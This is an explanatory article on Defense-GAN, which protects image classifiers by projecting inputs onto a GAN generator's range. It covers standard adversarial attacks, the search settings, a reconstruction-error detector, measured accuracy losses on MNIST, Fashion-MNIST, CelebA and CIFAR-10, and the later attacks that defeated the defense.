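# Defense-GAN: classifying images after projection onto a generator's range, and the attacks that defeated it

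## What problem was Defense-GAN meant to solve?

Defense-GAN is a method for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network mislabels them. Before an image reaches the classifier, Defense-GAN replaces it with the closest image that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. The replacement is meant to keep the image's content and remove the alteration. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) introduced the method in *Defense-GAN* and reported that classifiers of handwritten digits lost less than five percentage points of accuracy even when the attacker knew the whole defense. The same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the accuracy to 55% in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues then reduced it to 3% in *The Robust Manifold Defense*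 (2017, revised 2019).

### Adversarial examples and threat models

Athalye and colleagues define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to an original image x under some measure of distance, but that the classifier gives a label different from the true label of x. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed such images in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that an attacker can make them with one step of calculation per image. This method gave a simple classifier of handwritten digits an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger network mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

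Clean accuracy is the share of images a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and a stated perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A robust accuracy measured by running attacks is only an upper bound, and it may be far too high if the attack was poor. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that showing how strong a network is requires a proof, since an attack can only show how weak it is.

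The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defense. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random numbers that the defense draws while it runs. Samangouei and colleagues also tested an attacker who has those numbers. A black-box attacker sees no parameters and can only submit images and read the labels. In Samangouei and colleagues' experiments, this attacker starts with 150 real images, adds synthetic ones, collects the target classifier's labels for them, and trains a substitute network on the labeled images. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute. This often works because many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that images mislabeled by one network are often mislabeled by another.

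### Measuring the change

Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a change to an image whose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.3. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all pixels. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.

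Papers on Defense-GAN often give a "per-pixel" ℓ2 figure, which is the ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixels. Images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For example, Athalye and colleagues found that an attack on an undefended MNIST classifier needed a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.45, which they also reported as 0.0019 per pixel.

The name can mislead readers into thinking that a typical pixel changes by 0.0019. If the attacker changes all 784 pixels by the same amount a, the ℓ2 distance is a × √784, or 28a. A distance of 1.45 spread evenly therefore changes each pixel by about 0.05, or 5% of the range from black to white. The same distance is just enough to turn two black pixels white if the attacker leaves the others unchanged.

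### Three attacks

A classifier's loss J(x, y) grows as its output for image x moves away from the correct label y. Most attacks use the gradient of this loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of size ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

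Every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly ε, so the budget is an ℓ∞ bound. Samangouei and colleagues mostly set ε to 0.3. That allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.4, several times what an attacker needs to fool an undefended MNIST classifier. Digits remain recognizable under noise of this size because their pixels are nearly all black or white, but Samangouei and colleagues concede that even people find pictures of clothing hard to classify at this noise level.

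Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and returns to the permitted set after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here Π moves the image back inside the budget around the original x, whereas Defense-GAN's projection moves an image onto the range of a generator. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

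The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. It solves

minimize ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖ₚ its size in the chosen norm. The function f is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. In the version that Carlini and Wagner preferred, f compares the network's raw score for the label the attacker wants with its highest score for any other label. The constant c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label, and the attacker finds a good value by repeated search. The basic attack has no fixed budget, so the distance is a result of the attack and not a limit on it.

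### The defenses already on offer

Samangouei and colleagues sorted existing defenses into three groups and argued that each protected against white-box or black-box attacks but not both. They objected that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, helps most when the attacker uses the same method the defender used in training. They meant training on FGSM examples, the version they compared with Defense-GAN. Mądry and colleagues had meanwhile trained on PGD examples and kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks in their tests.

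Defensive distillation, from the second group, trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, which shrinks the gradients that an attacker can use. Its inventors had reported a fall in attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, with full white-box access. (Samangouei and colleagues nonetheless described distillation as effective against white-box attacks.)

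Defense-GAN belongs to the third group, which tries to clean the input before classification. It was appealing because the defender can put it in front of any classifier without changing the classifier or assuming anything about how the attacker works.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and estimates which it is. Training adjusts D to tell the two apart and G to make that harder, which in symbols is

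min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E denotes an average, over real images x in the first term and random codes z in the second. After training, the defender can discard D. What matters for Defense-GAN is the range of the generator, the set of all images G(z) for some z. Because z has far fewer entries than an image has pixels, the range is a thin sheet inside the space of all possible images. Projection means replacing an image x by the image in the range that is closest to it.

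Original GANs are hard to train. When the discriminator becomes too good, the generator's gradient shrinks toward zero. Samangouei and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN because its training is more stable. It compares real and generated images using the Wasserstein distance, informally the least work needed to move one distribution's mass until it matches the other. Under mild conditions, this distance changes smoothly as the generator improves, so it gives the generator a usable gradient.

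Defense-GAN uses the training procedure that Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017), which adds a penalty to keep the length of the discriminator's gradients near one. They tried 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs. At a middling standard of image quality, 147 designs succeeded only with their procedure, 42 with both theirs and the ordinary one, and none with only the ordinary one.

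### The datasets

Work on Defense-GAN uses four image datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9 in grayscale. Fashion-MNIST has the same format and size but shows ten kinds of clothing, which are harder to tell apart. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of faces, which Samangouei and colleagues cropped to 64 × 64 color pixels and classified by gender into two classes. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes and is the usual next test after MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues did not claim that Defense-GAN worked on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it on MNIST, which is much easier to defend.

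### The manifold hypothesis

Nearly every possible grid of pixel values looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is that the rare grids showing recognizable things lie along "some coherent geometric structure", in the wording of *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023). A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Since training pushes the generator G towards images that resemble the training data, Samangouei and colleagues expected legitimate images to lie close to the range of G and adversarial ones further away.

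*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) explains why projection should help. Suppose that each class of images occupies its own surface, and that the classifier labels every point on these surfaces correctly. Any image it mislabels must then lie off all of them, and moving that image to the nearest surface should restore the correct label. The true surfaces are unknown, so the defender trains a generator to approximate them and searches its latent codes for the generated image closest to the input.

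This reasoning needs two separate assumptions:

- **Clean images are nearly reproducible.** For almost every real image x there is a latent code z that makes G(z) very close to x. If this fails, the defense damages images that nobody has attacked.
- **The range holds no harmful neighbors.** There is no z for which G(z) is close to a real image and the classifier mislabels G(z). If this fails, an attacker can submit that G(z), and a perfect projection will hand it to the classifier unchanged.

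Samangouei and colleagues had much better support for the first. They cite a theoretical result that the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and the generator's distribution converges to that of the data during training. For the second, they had their experiments and a hypothesis that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

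Even a perfect generator would not guarantee the second assumption, because it would produce natural images, and classifiers make mistakes on those too. The MNIST classifier that Athalye and colleagues trained mislabeled about 0.7% of clean test images. Whether the range is safe therefore depends on the classifier as well as the generator.

There was some evidence that adversarial examples are unusual images. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) trained a density model, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on clean photographs. The model typically gave adversarial examples a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than clean images. But random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood and did far less harm to accuracy, so an improbable image is not necessarily adversarial. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples without referring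 to the surface of natural images. In a linear classifier, a change of ε to each of n pixels can shift the output by ε times n times the average size of a weight, so with enough pixels, many tiny changes add up to a large one. Under this explanation, a harmful change could also run along the surface.

The hypothesis is also difficult to test. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) calls it extremely hard to decide whether a natural image is on or off the manifold, so researchers use learned substitutes for the manifold, such as a generator's range.

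Two other defenses from 2017 relied on the same intuition. PixelDefend used its density model to adjust an incoming image pixel by pixel, within a small limit, to make it more probable. MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) passed the image through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images, to move it back towards the surface where clean images lie. Meng and Chen included the assumption in their definition of an adversarial image, which covers only images that do not occur naturally.

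They also acknowledged that MagNet was vulnerable to white-box attacks. Its autoencoder is a feedforward network, which computes its output in a single pass, and a white-box attacker can take gradients through it as easily as through the classifier. When they gave the Carlini-Wagner attack these gradients, accuracy on the resulting images fell to zero. Samangouei and colleagues regarded MagNet as the closest defense to their own, but they replaced the autoencoder with a GAN and found the latent code by gradient descent instead of a single pass through an encoder. They argued that the second change made Defense-GAN more robust, especially to white-box attacks.

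## How does Defense-GAN find the closest generated image?

For each incoming image x, Defense-GAN searches for the latent code z that makes the reconstruction error

E(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖²

as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of G(z) and those of x. The generator's weights stay fixed during the search, and only z changes. No formula gives the best z, because G is a neural network with several nonlinear layers, so Samangouei and colleagues approximate it by gradient descent from several random starting points.

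### The search

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each one, take L steps of gradient descent on E.
3. Compare the R final errors and keep the code z* with the smallest.
4. Give G(z*) to the classifier and return its label.

A single step of gradient descent changes the code as follows:

z ← z − η · 2 J(z)ᵀ (G(z) − x)

Here η is the learning rate, and J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of every pixel of G(z) with respect to every entry of z. In practice, the computer generates G(z), subtracts x, and passes the difference backwards through the generator to compute how each entry of z should change. The search doesn't use the classifier. It chooses a generated image by pixel differences alone, even if another image that is almost as close shows a different digit.

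Samangouei and colleagues used L = 200 and R = 10 in their main experiments on digits and clothing, and R = 2 on the CelebA faces. Jalal and colleagues list the other settings as a learning rate of 10 and a momentum of 0.7. With momentum, each update also includes a fraction of the previous one, here 0.7, so steps that keep pointing the same way grow to about 3.3 times their normal size. The learning rate may be less extreme than it looks, because Samangouei and colleagues also describe E as a mean squared error. If the program averages over the 784 pixels instead of summing, a rate of 10 is equivalent to about 0.013 in the formula above.

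With these settings, classifying one digit takes 2,000 passes forwards and backwards through the generator. Athalye and colleagues used a much longer search in their attack experiments. According to Jalal and colleagues, it ran 20,000 steps for each of 20 restarts, with a learning rate of 500, which comes to 400,000 passes. Published accuracies for "Defense-GAN" were therefore measured with two quite different searches.

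Because L is fixed, the search stops after L steps even if it has not converged. Jalal and colleagues point out that after only 200 steps, reconstructions of the same image can vary a lot between runs. A longer search reduces the error, but beyond some point the reconstruction also starts to reproduce the adversarial noise.

### Why one start is not enough

Gradient descent only moves downhill, so if E has several valleys, the search ends in the one where it started, and that valley may not be the deepest.

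A small example shows how this can change the label. Suppose that an "image" has only two pixels, that the latent code is a single number, and that the generator is G(z) = (z, z²). Its range is a parabola. Let the class of an image be the sign of its first coordinate, so that the right half of the parabola is one class and the left half the other. The input is x = (0.2, 2), which lies above the parabola and slightly to the right of its axis. The reconstruction error is

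E(z) = (z − 0.2)² + (z² − 2)²

and its derivative is 4z³ − 6z − 0.4, which is zero at three points:

| z | Generated point G(z) | Error E(z) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.257 | (1.257, 1.580) | 1.29 | lowest point, correct class |
| −0.067 | (−0.067, 0.004) | 4.05 | top of the hump between the valleys |
| −1.190 | (−1.190, 1.416) | 2.27 | second valley, wrong class |

With a learning rate of 0.05 and no momentum, a search that starts at z = 0.5 moves to 0.645, then 0.805, and settles at 1.257. One that starts at −0.5 moves to −0.605, then −0.722, and settles at −1.190. More steps would not help the second search, because it has settled at a local minimum, where the error rises in both directions.

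If the starting code comes from a standard normal distribution and the steps are small, the search fails whenever the start is below −0.067, which happens about 47% of the time. With several independent starts, the defense fails only if all of them are below −0.067, because a successful search has a smaller error than a failed one and is therefore selected. The probability of failure falls to 22% with two starts, 2.4% with five and 0.06% with ten.

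Restarts also mattered with real generators, which have far more complicated valleys. In Samangouei and colleagues' tests with L = 100, one classifier's accuracy on clean MNIST digits rose from 70% with one start to 98% with ten. *Recovering compressed images for automatic crack segmentation using generative models* (2020) reports that the same kind of search, used to restore compressed photographs of cracks, was sometimes trapped in local optima. The remedy there was also ten random starts, each run for 200 steps.

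Restarts help only when the search misses the closest point. If an attacker moves the input in the example from (0.2, 2) to (−0.01, 2), the closest point on the parabola is on the left, so even a perfect search returns a point from the wrong class.

### Earlier work on inverting generators

Before Defense-GAN, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) used the same search in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models* to recover an image from a small number of measurements. They credit Antonia Creswell and Anil Bharath (2016) and Zachary Lipton and Subarna Tripathi (2017) with finding latent codes for complete images by gradient descent. Ajil Jalal and Alexandros Dimakis, who both worked on the compressed sensing paper, later helped develop the attack that cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%.

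In compressed sensing, the goal is to recover an image x from a short list of numbers y = Ax + noise, where A is a known matrix with fewer rows than x has pixels. Many images fit the same measurements. Bora and colleagues chose among them by assuming that the true image lies near the range of a generator G, and minimized ‖AG(z) − y‖² over z. With 25 measurements per digit, they matched the results that Lasso, a standard method that assumes most pixels are zero, achieved with 400. Defense-GAN solves the special case in which A leaves the image unchanged and the noise is the attacker's perturbation.

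Bora and colleagues also used similar settings, with ten restarts of 1,000 steps on MNIST and two restarts of 500 steps on CelebA, and kept the result that best fitted the measurements. They added a penalty proportional to ‖z‖², which keeps the search among codes like those the generator often received in training. Defense-GAN's objective has no such penalty, so its search may reach codes that the generator rarely or never received.

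Bora and colleagues divide the final error into parts, two of which apply directly to Defense-GAN. Representation error is the distance from the image to the nearest point of the range, and optimization error is the error added when the search misses that point. To separate the two, they first ran the search on images the generator had produced, which have zero representation error, and it recovered them almost perfectly. They then ran it on complete real images from the test set, which is exactly Defense-GAN's task, and found a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel on MNIST. Assuming that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones, they concluded that representation error was the larger problem.

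A squared error of 0.005 per pixel adds up to 3.9 over a whole digit, an ℓ2 distance of about 2. Athalye and colleagues needed a mean distance of only 1.45 to fool an undefended MNIST classifier. This suggests projection can move a clean digit further than an attack does, although Bora and colleagues used a different generator, with a code of only 20 numbers, and Samangouei and colleagues' generator may have come closer to the original images. Most such changes are harmless because they aren't chosen to fool the classifier.

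Bora and colleagues also proved a bound on the total error, and for Defense-GAN's special case a simpler one follows from the triangle inequality. Let r be the distance from the clean image x to the range, δ the attacker's change, and s the extra distance due to an imperfect search. The point of the range nearest to x is at most r + ‖δ‖ away from the attacked image x + δ. The search therefore ends at most r + ‖δ‖ + s away from x + δ, and so

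‖G(z*) − x‖ ≤ r + 2‖δ‖ + s

With a perfect generator and a perfect search, r and s are zero, but the 2‖δ‖ term remains. The reconstruction can be further from the clean image than the attacked image was. Projection removes only the part of a change that points away from the range. Most of random noise does, because the range has few dimensions, but an attacker can choose a change that points along the range.

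*A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) proves that a form of gradient descent reaches the global minimum when the generator's weights are random and the measurements contain no noise. Defense-GAN meets neither condition, because its generator has trained weights and it is designed for images with added perturbations. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), finding a good code typically takes hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts, so L = 200 is at the low end.

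### The networks and the two ways of training the classifier

The generator for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is small by current standards. A fully connected layer expands the latent code to 4,096 numbers, and three transposed convolution layers, which build an image up from a coarse grid, turn these into a picture. All three use 5 × 5 filters and have 256, 128 and 1 output channels, respectively. A final sigmoid function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The CelebA version has an additional layer with 128 channels.

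Samangouei and colleagues protected several classifiers with this generator, which they label with letters:

| Classifier | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers before the output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64 filters of 5 × 5, then 64 of 5 × 5 | 128 units |
| B | 64 of 8 × 8, 128 of 6 × 6, then 128 of 5 × 5 | none |
| C | 128 of 3 × 3, then 64 of 3 × 3 | 128 units |
| D | none | 200 units, then 200 |

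All four use dropout, which switches off random units during training. Classifiers E and F are D and B without it.

The defender can train the classifier on the original images, on their reconstructions, or on a mixture of both. Samangouei and colleagues call the first version Defense-GAN-Orig and the second Defense-GAN-Rec. In theory the choice should not matter if the generator is good enough, and these two versions performed similarly in the paper's black-box tests on MNIST.

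Training the classifier on reconstructions helps when the generator is imperfect. The classifier receives only reconstructions once the defense is running, so training on them means it can learn to cope with the generator's usual flaws. However, the defender must retrain the classifier and run the search on every training image. Samangouei and colleagues' published code can save the reconstructions in advance or compute them during training, but the second option is slow when L is large, according to the code's instructions.

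### Running time

Samangouei and colleagues measured an average of 0.675 seconds to reconstruct an image with L = 200 and R = 10 on an NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN X, a graphics processor from 2015. At that speed, reconstructing their 50,000 training images one after another would take more than nine hours.

The time is nearly proportional to L, because each step depends on the result of the one before. With ten restarts, it was 0.170 seconds for 50 steps, 0.338 for 100 and 0.675 for 200. Restarts add much less time, because the processor can run them in parallel. At L = 200, going from one start to twenty raised the time only from 0.543 to 0.825 seconds.

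Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *PuVAE*, with self-driving cars in mind. On a newer processor, they found that Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds to clean a batch of 128 digits with 200 steps and 20 starts, or about 0.12 seconds per digit. PuVAE took 0.11 seconds for the whole batch. It uses a variational autoencoder, which can both rebuild images and generate new ones. In a single pass, it produces one candidate for each of the ten classes, then keeps the one closest to the input.

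Hwang and colleagues then limited both methods to one second per batch. Against four attacks on one MNIST classifier, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell from 85–90% to 69–74%, while their own method still scored 81–92%. But they aimed these attacks at the classifier alone and did not test the weakness of single-pass methods, such as MagNet, to white-box attacks.

### Flagging images far from the range

The search also produces a possible warning signal at no extra cost. If clean images lie near the range and attacked ones further away, then a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. Samangouei and colleagues propose to flag an image whenever

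‖G(z*) − x‖² > θ

for some threshold θ. The detector is optional in Defense-GAN. Jalal and colleagues built a similar test into a simplified defense called Invert and Classify, which refuses to label an image that is too far from its reconstruction.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly flags more clean images. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images wrongly flagged, for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

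Samangouei and colleagues tested the detector on clean test images and on FGSM versions of them. It worked well when L and R were large, and the number of restarts, R, had a particularly strong effect. This is probably because a search can end in the wrong valley. In the parabola example, such a search reports an error of 2.27 instead of 1.29, and an error inflated this way can make a clean image look like an attacked one.

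When ε was very small, the detector could not catch many attacks without also flagging many clean images. A rough calculation suggests why. If the generator reproduces none of the change, an FGSM attack adds up to about ε² per pixel to the squared error. For ε = 0.3 this is 0.09, many times the 0.005 that Bora and colleagues measured on clean digits. For ε = 0.1 it is only 0.01, and the ordinary variation between clean digits can hide much of it.

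Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, tested the detector independently on 1,000 MNIST images, with L = 100 and R = 10. They compared it with MagNet and with their own detector, an autoencoder that also receives the label the classifier has predicted and tries to rebuild the image as a member of that class. The attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. They obtained these AUC values:

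| Change to the image | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Kalaria and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| FGSM variant with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Random noise, up to 0.1 per pixel | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

For random noise, a value near 0.5 is desirable, because noise rarely changes the label and a flag would be a false alarm. Defense-GAN did well on noise but poorly on the three attacks with a small fixed budget. It scored high on Carlini-Wagner and on DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes. Both attacks search for small changes, but Kalaria and colleagues set no budget for them, so the changes may have been larger than in the other rows. The short search may also have lowered Defense-GAN's scores.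 Even so, Defense-GAN took 2.8 seconds per image, which was so slow that they tested only a tenth of the MNIST test set.

A longer search would not help against an attacker who submits an image from the generator's range, because such an image has a reconstruction error close to zero, whatever label the classifier gives it.

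## How much did clean accuracy depend on the generator and the search?

Defense-GAN replaces every image with a reconstruction, so it can lower accuracy even without an attacker. The loss depends on how closely the generator can reproduce real images and how well the search finds the right latent code. On MNIST, changing only the search settings moved clean accuracy between 70% and 99.7%. On CIFAR-10, a classifier correctly classified fewer than half of the reconstructions.

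### The convergence theorem

The inventors of Defense-GAN had a theoretical reason to expect only a small loss. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that

average over x of (min over z of ‖Gₜ(z) − x‖) → 0 as t → ∞

where x is a real image and Gₜ is the generator after t steps of training. They assume that both networks have enough capacity to represent the data, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that each update of the generator improves the training objective.

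The proof starts from an earlier result that, under these assumptions, the probability density of generated images approaches that of real ones. If an image has positive density under the generator, some latent code produces it exactly, so its reconstruction error is zero. The remaining images become so rare that their contribution to the average error approaches zero.

The theorem guarantees little about a real generator. It applies only in the limit of infinite training and gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't bound the error after any finite number of steps. It also assumes that the search finds the exact minimum over z. Kabkab and colleagues concede that the conditions may be too strict in practice, because training the discriminator to its optimum at every step may be numerically infeasible.

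The proof also assumes that generated images have a probability density over the space of all images. But if the latent code has fewer entries than the image has pixels, the generator's range has zero volume, and no such density exists however long the training lasts. The range may still pass close to every real image, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

A generator might also reproduce only the images it saw in training. Webster (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, tested for this memorization by comparing reconstruction errors on training and test images. Memorization was undetectable in GANs but easy to detect in generators trained without a discriminator. So when a GAN reproduces new images badly, memorization is probably not the reason.

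### More steps and more restarts on MNIST

Samangouei and colleagues measured how the search settings affected the accuracy of classifier F, which has three convolutional layers and no dropout. They used both clean test digits and FGSM versions with ε = 0.3. The attacker computed the noise on a substitute network and took no gradients through the projection, so the results measure only how well the projection removes noise that wasn't designed to survive it.

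With ten restarts and a classifier trained on reconstructions, they obtained these accuracies:

| Steps L | Clean digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

On clean digits, a longer search always helped, cutting the error rate from 7.3% to 0.4%. On attacked digits, accuracy leveled off between 400 and 800 steps and then dropped by about 2.5 points, several times the spread that Samangouei and colleagues report for these measurements. A classifier trained on original images had a similar drop, from 93.1% at 400 steps to 90.1% at 1,600.

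Restarts had a larger effect. With L fixed at 100, the same classifier scored as follows:

| Restarts R | Clean digits | Attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

The two tables report clean accuracies of 97.3% and 98.1% for the same setting, L = 100 and R = 10, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little.

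Restarts were also a better use of computing time than extra steps. Twenty searches of 100 steps take 2,000 passes through the generator, and ten searches of 1,600 steps take 16,000. Both gave almost the same clean accuracy, but the twenty short searches scored nearly four points higher on attacked digits. The short searches were also more accurate, on both clean and attacked digits, than the ten searches of 200 steps (L = 200, R = 10) that Samangouei and colleagues chose for their main experiments. On the processor they used, the short searches took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 0.68.

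### Why a closer fit also restores the attack

The search never sees the clean image x. It sees x + δ, where δ is the attacker's change, and tries to match that. Expanding the reconstruction error gives

‖G(z) − (x + δ)‖² = ‖G(z) − x‖² − 2 (G(z) − x) · δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term doesn't depend on z, so the search can't affect it. The first term is smallest when the reconstruction equals the clean image. The middle term lowers the total whenever the reconstruction differs from the clean image in the same direction as the attacker's change. The search can therefore lower the total by copying that change, as far as the generator can produce it.

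Early in the search, the reconstruction may show the wrong digit or a badly placed stroke, and correcting that reduces the error most. Once the strokes match on a noisy image, most of the remaining error is noise, and further steps can reduce it only by fitting the noise. On a clean image, the same late steps restore real detail, such as the exact thickness of a line. Gradient descent reduces the error in both cases, whether it comes from noise or from missing detail.

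Stopping early is therefore part of the defense, although describing the method as a projection suggests that a more exact search should always be better. The extra restarts probably did less harm because they gave the search more chances to find the right digit, while each run was still too short to fit the fine detail. Samangouei and colleagues stopped at 20 restarts, so it is unclear whether accuracy on attacked digits would eventually fall with more restarts too.

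The defender has to choose one L and one R without knowing which images an attacker has changed. Of the seven step counts, 1,600 was best for clean digits and 400 was best for this attack. The best count might be different for another attack. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is critical and may be hard to make without knowing the attack.

### Larger losses on clothing

The generator had more trouble with Fashion-MNIST. These are the accuracies of classifier F with ten restarts, for the version trained on reconstructions and the version trained on original images:

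| Steps L | Clean, trained on reconstructions | Clean, trained on originals | Attacked, trained on reconstructions | Attacked, trained on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80.4% | 76.0% | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 100 | 91.0% | 81.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| 400 | 94.9% | 85.6% | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| 800 | 95.9% | 88.3% | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| 1,600 | 96.4% | 91.3% | 53.4% | 49.5% |

On MNIST with ten restarts, the gap in clean accuracy between the two versions never exceeded 2.5 points, but it reached nine points on clothing images. The generator probably loses fabric texture and small details that a classifier trained on the original photographs uses.

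With one restart and 100 steps, the gap on clothing was 28 points, 84% against 56%. More restarts didn't always help the version trained on originals. Its clean accuracy was 78% with two restarts, 67% with five and 82% with ten. The chance variation between runs that Samangouei and colleagues report is too small to explain the drop to 67%.

Accuracy on attacked clothing stayed low at every setting, partly because noise with ε = 0.3 obscures clothing far more than digits. It also showed no clear decline in long searches. The drop from 55.2% to 53.4% is within the reported spread, and the version trained on originals did best at 1,600 steps. The search may have ended while it was still recovering the garment's shape, before it began to fit the noise.

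Classifier F scored 96.4% on reconstructions of clean Fashion-MNIST images, higher than any accuracy Samangouei and colleagues list for an undefended classifier on the original images. The best of those was 93.5%, for A, while B, which is F with dropout, reached only 74.7%. The result is puzzling because a reconstruction is computed from the original image without its label, so it can't contain more information about the class than the original does. Reconstruction could make that information easier to use by removing irrelevant variation. F may also be a better classifier than A, but its undefended accuracy is not listed. Samangouei and colleagues don't explain the result.

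Later measurements make 96.4% look unusual. Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019), in *Invert and Defend*, tested Defense-GAN again with different generators. They found that projection cost 11 points on clean clothing:

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Defense-GAN, clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 81% |
| CelebA | 97% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 44% |

### Low pixel error, wrong class

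On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN reduced clean accuracy to 44%, less than half of what the classifier scored without it. Accuracy was still 43% under an FGSM attack on the classifier alone, with ε = 8/255. Judged only by that one-point drop, the defense would look excellent, although it mislabeled most images with and without the attack.

The search wasn't failing at its own task. Lin and colleagues compared several ways of finding a latent code for CIFAR-10 test images and gave the reconstructions to a classifier trained beforehand:

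| Method | Mean squared pixel error | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| Their encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| Their encoder, then 200 steps of gradient descent | 0.08 | 59% |
| AGE, an earlier encoder method | 0.06 | 43% |
| ALI, an earlier encoder method | 0.32 | 35% |

An encoder is a network that estimates the latent code from the image in one pass. Gradient descent had by far the lowest pixel error, but its reconstructions kept the class much less often than those from Lin and colleagues' encoder. When they started from the encoder's code and ran 200 steps of gradient descent, the pixel error fell from 0.10 to 0.08 and the accuracy did not change. The ALI result shows that a high pixel error does not by itself improve accuracy.

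Squared error counts every pixel equally, but the class may depend on only a few. Suppose an animal's face fills 5% of a photograph. One reconstruction blurs the face, making each of its pixels wrong by 0.3, but copies everything else perfectly. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.3² = 0.0045. Another keeps the face sharp but makes the whole picture brighter by 0.1, so its error is 0.1² = 0.01. Defense-GAN would choose the reconstruction with the blurred face, even though a classifier could probably recognize the animal only in the brighter one.

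Minimizing squared error often produces blur. If the generator can't place an edge exactly, a soft edge gives a lower error than a sharp one in the wrong position. Lin and colleagues note that many training images have no exact match in the generator's range, and that forcing an encoder to minimize pixel error on them produces blurry reconstructions. They therefore trained their encoder on generated images, with a second network that penalized unrealistic results. When they removed that penalty and minimized only pixel error, the error fell, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

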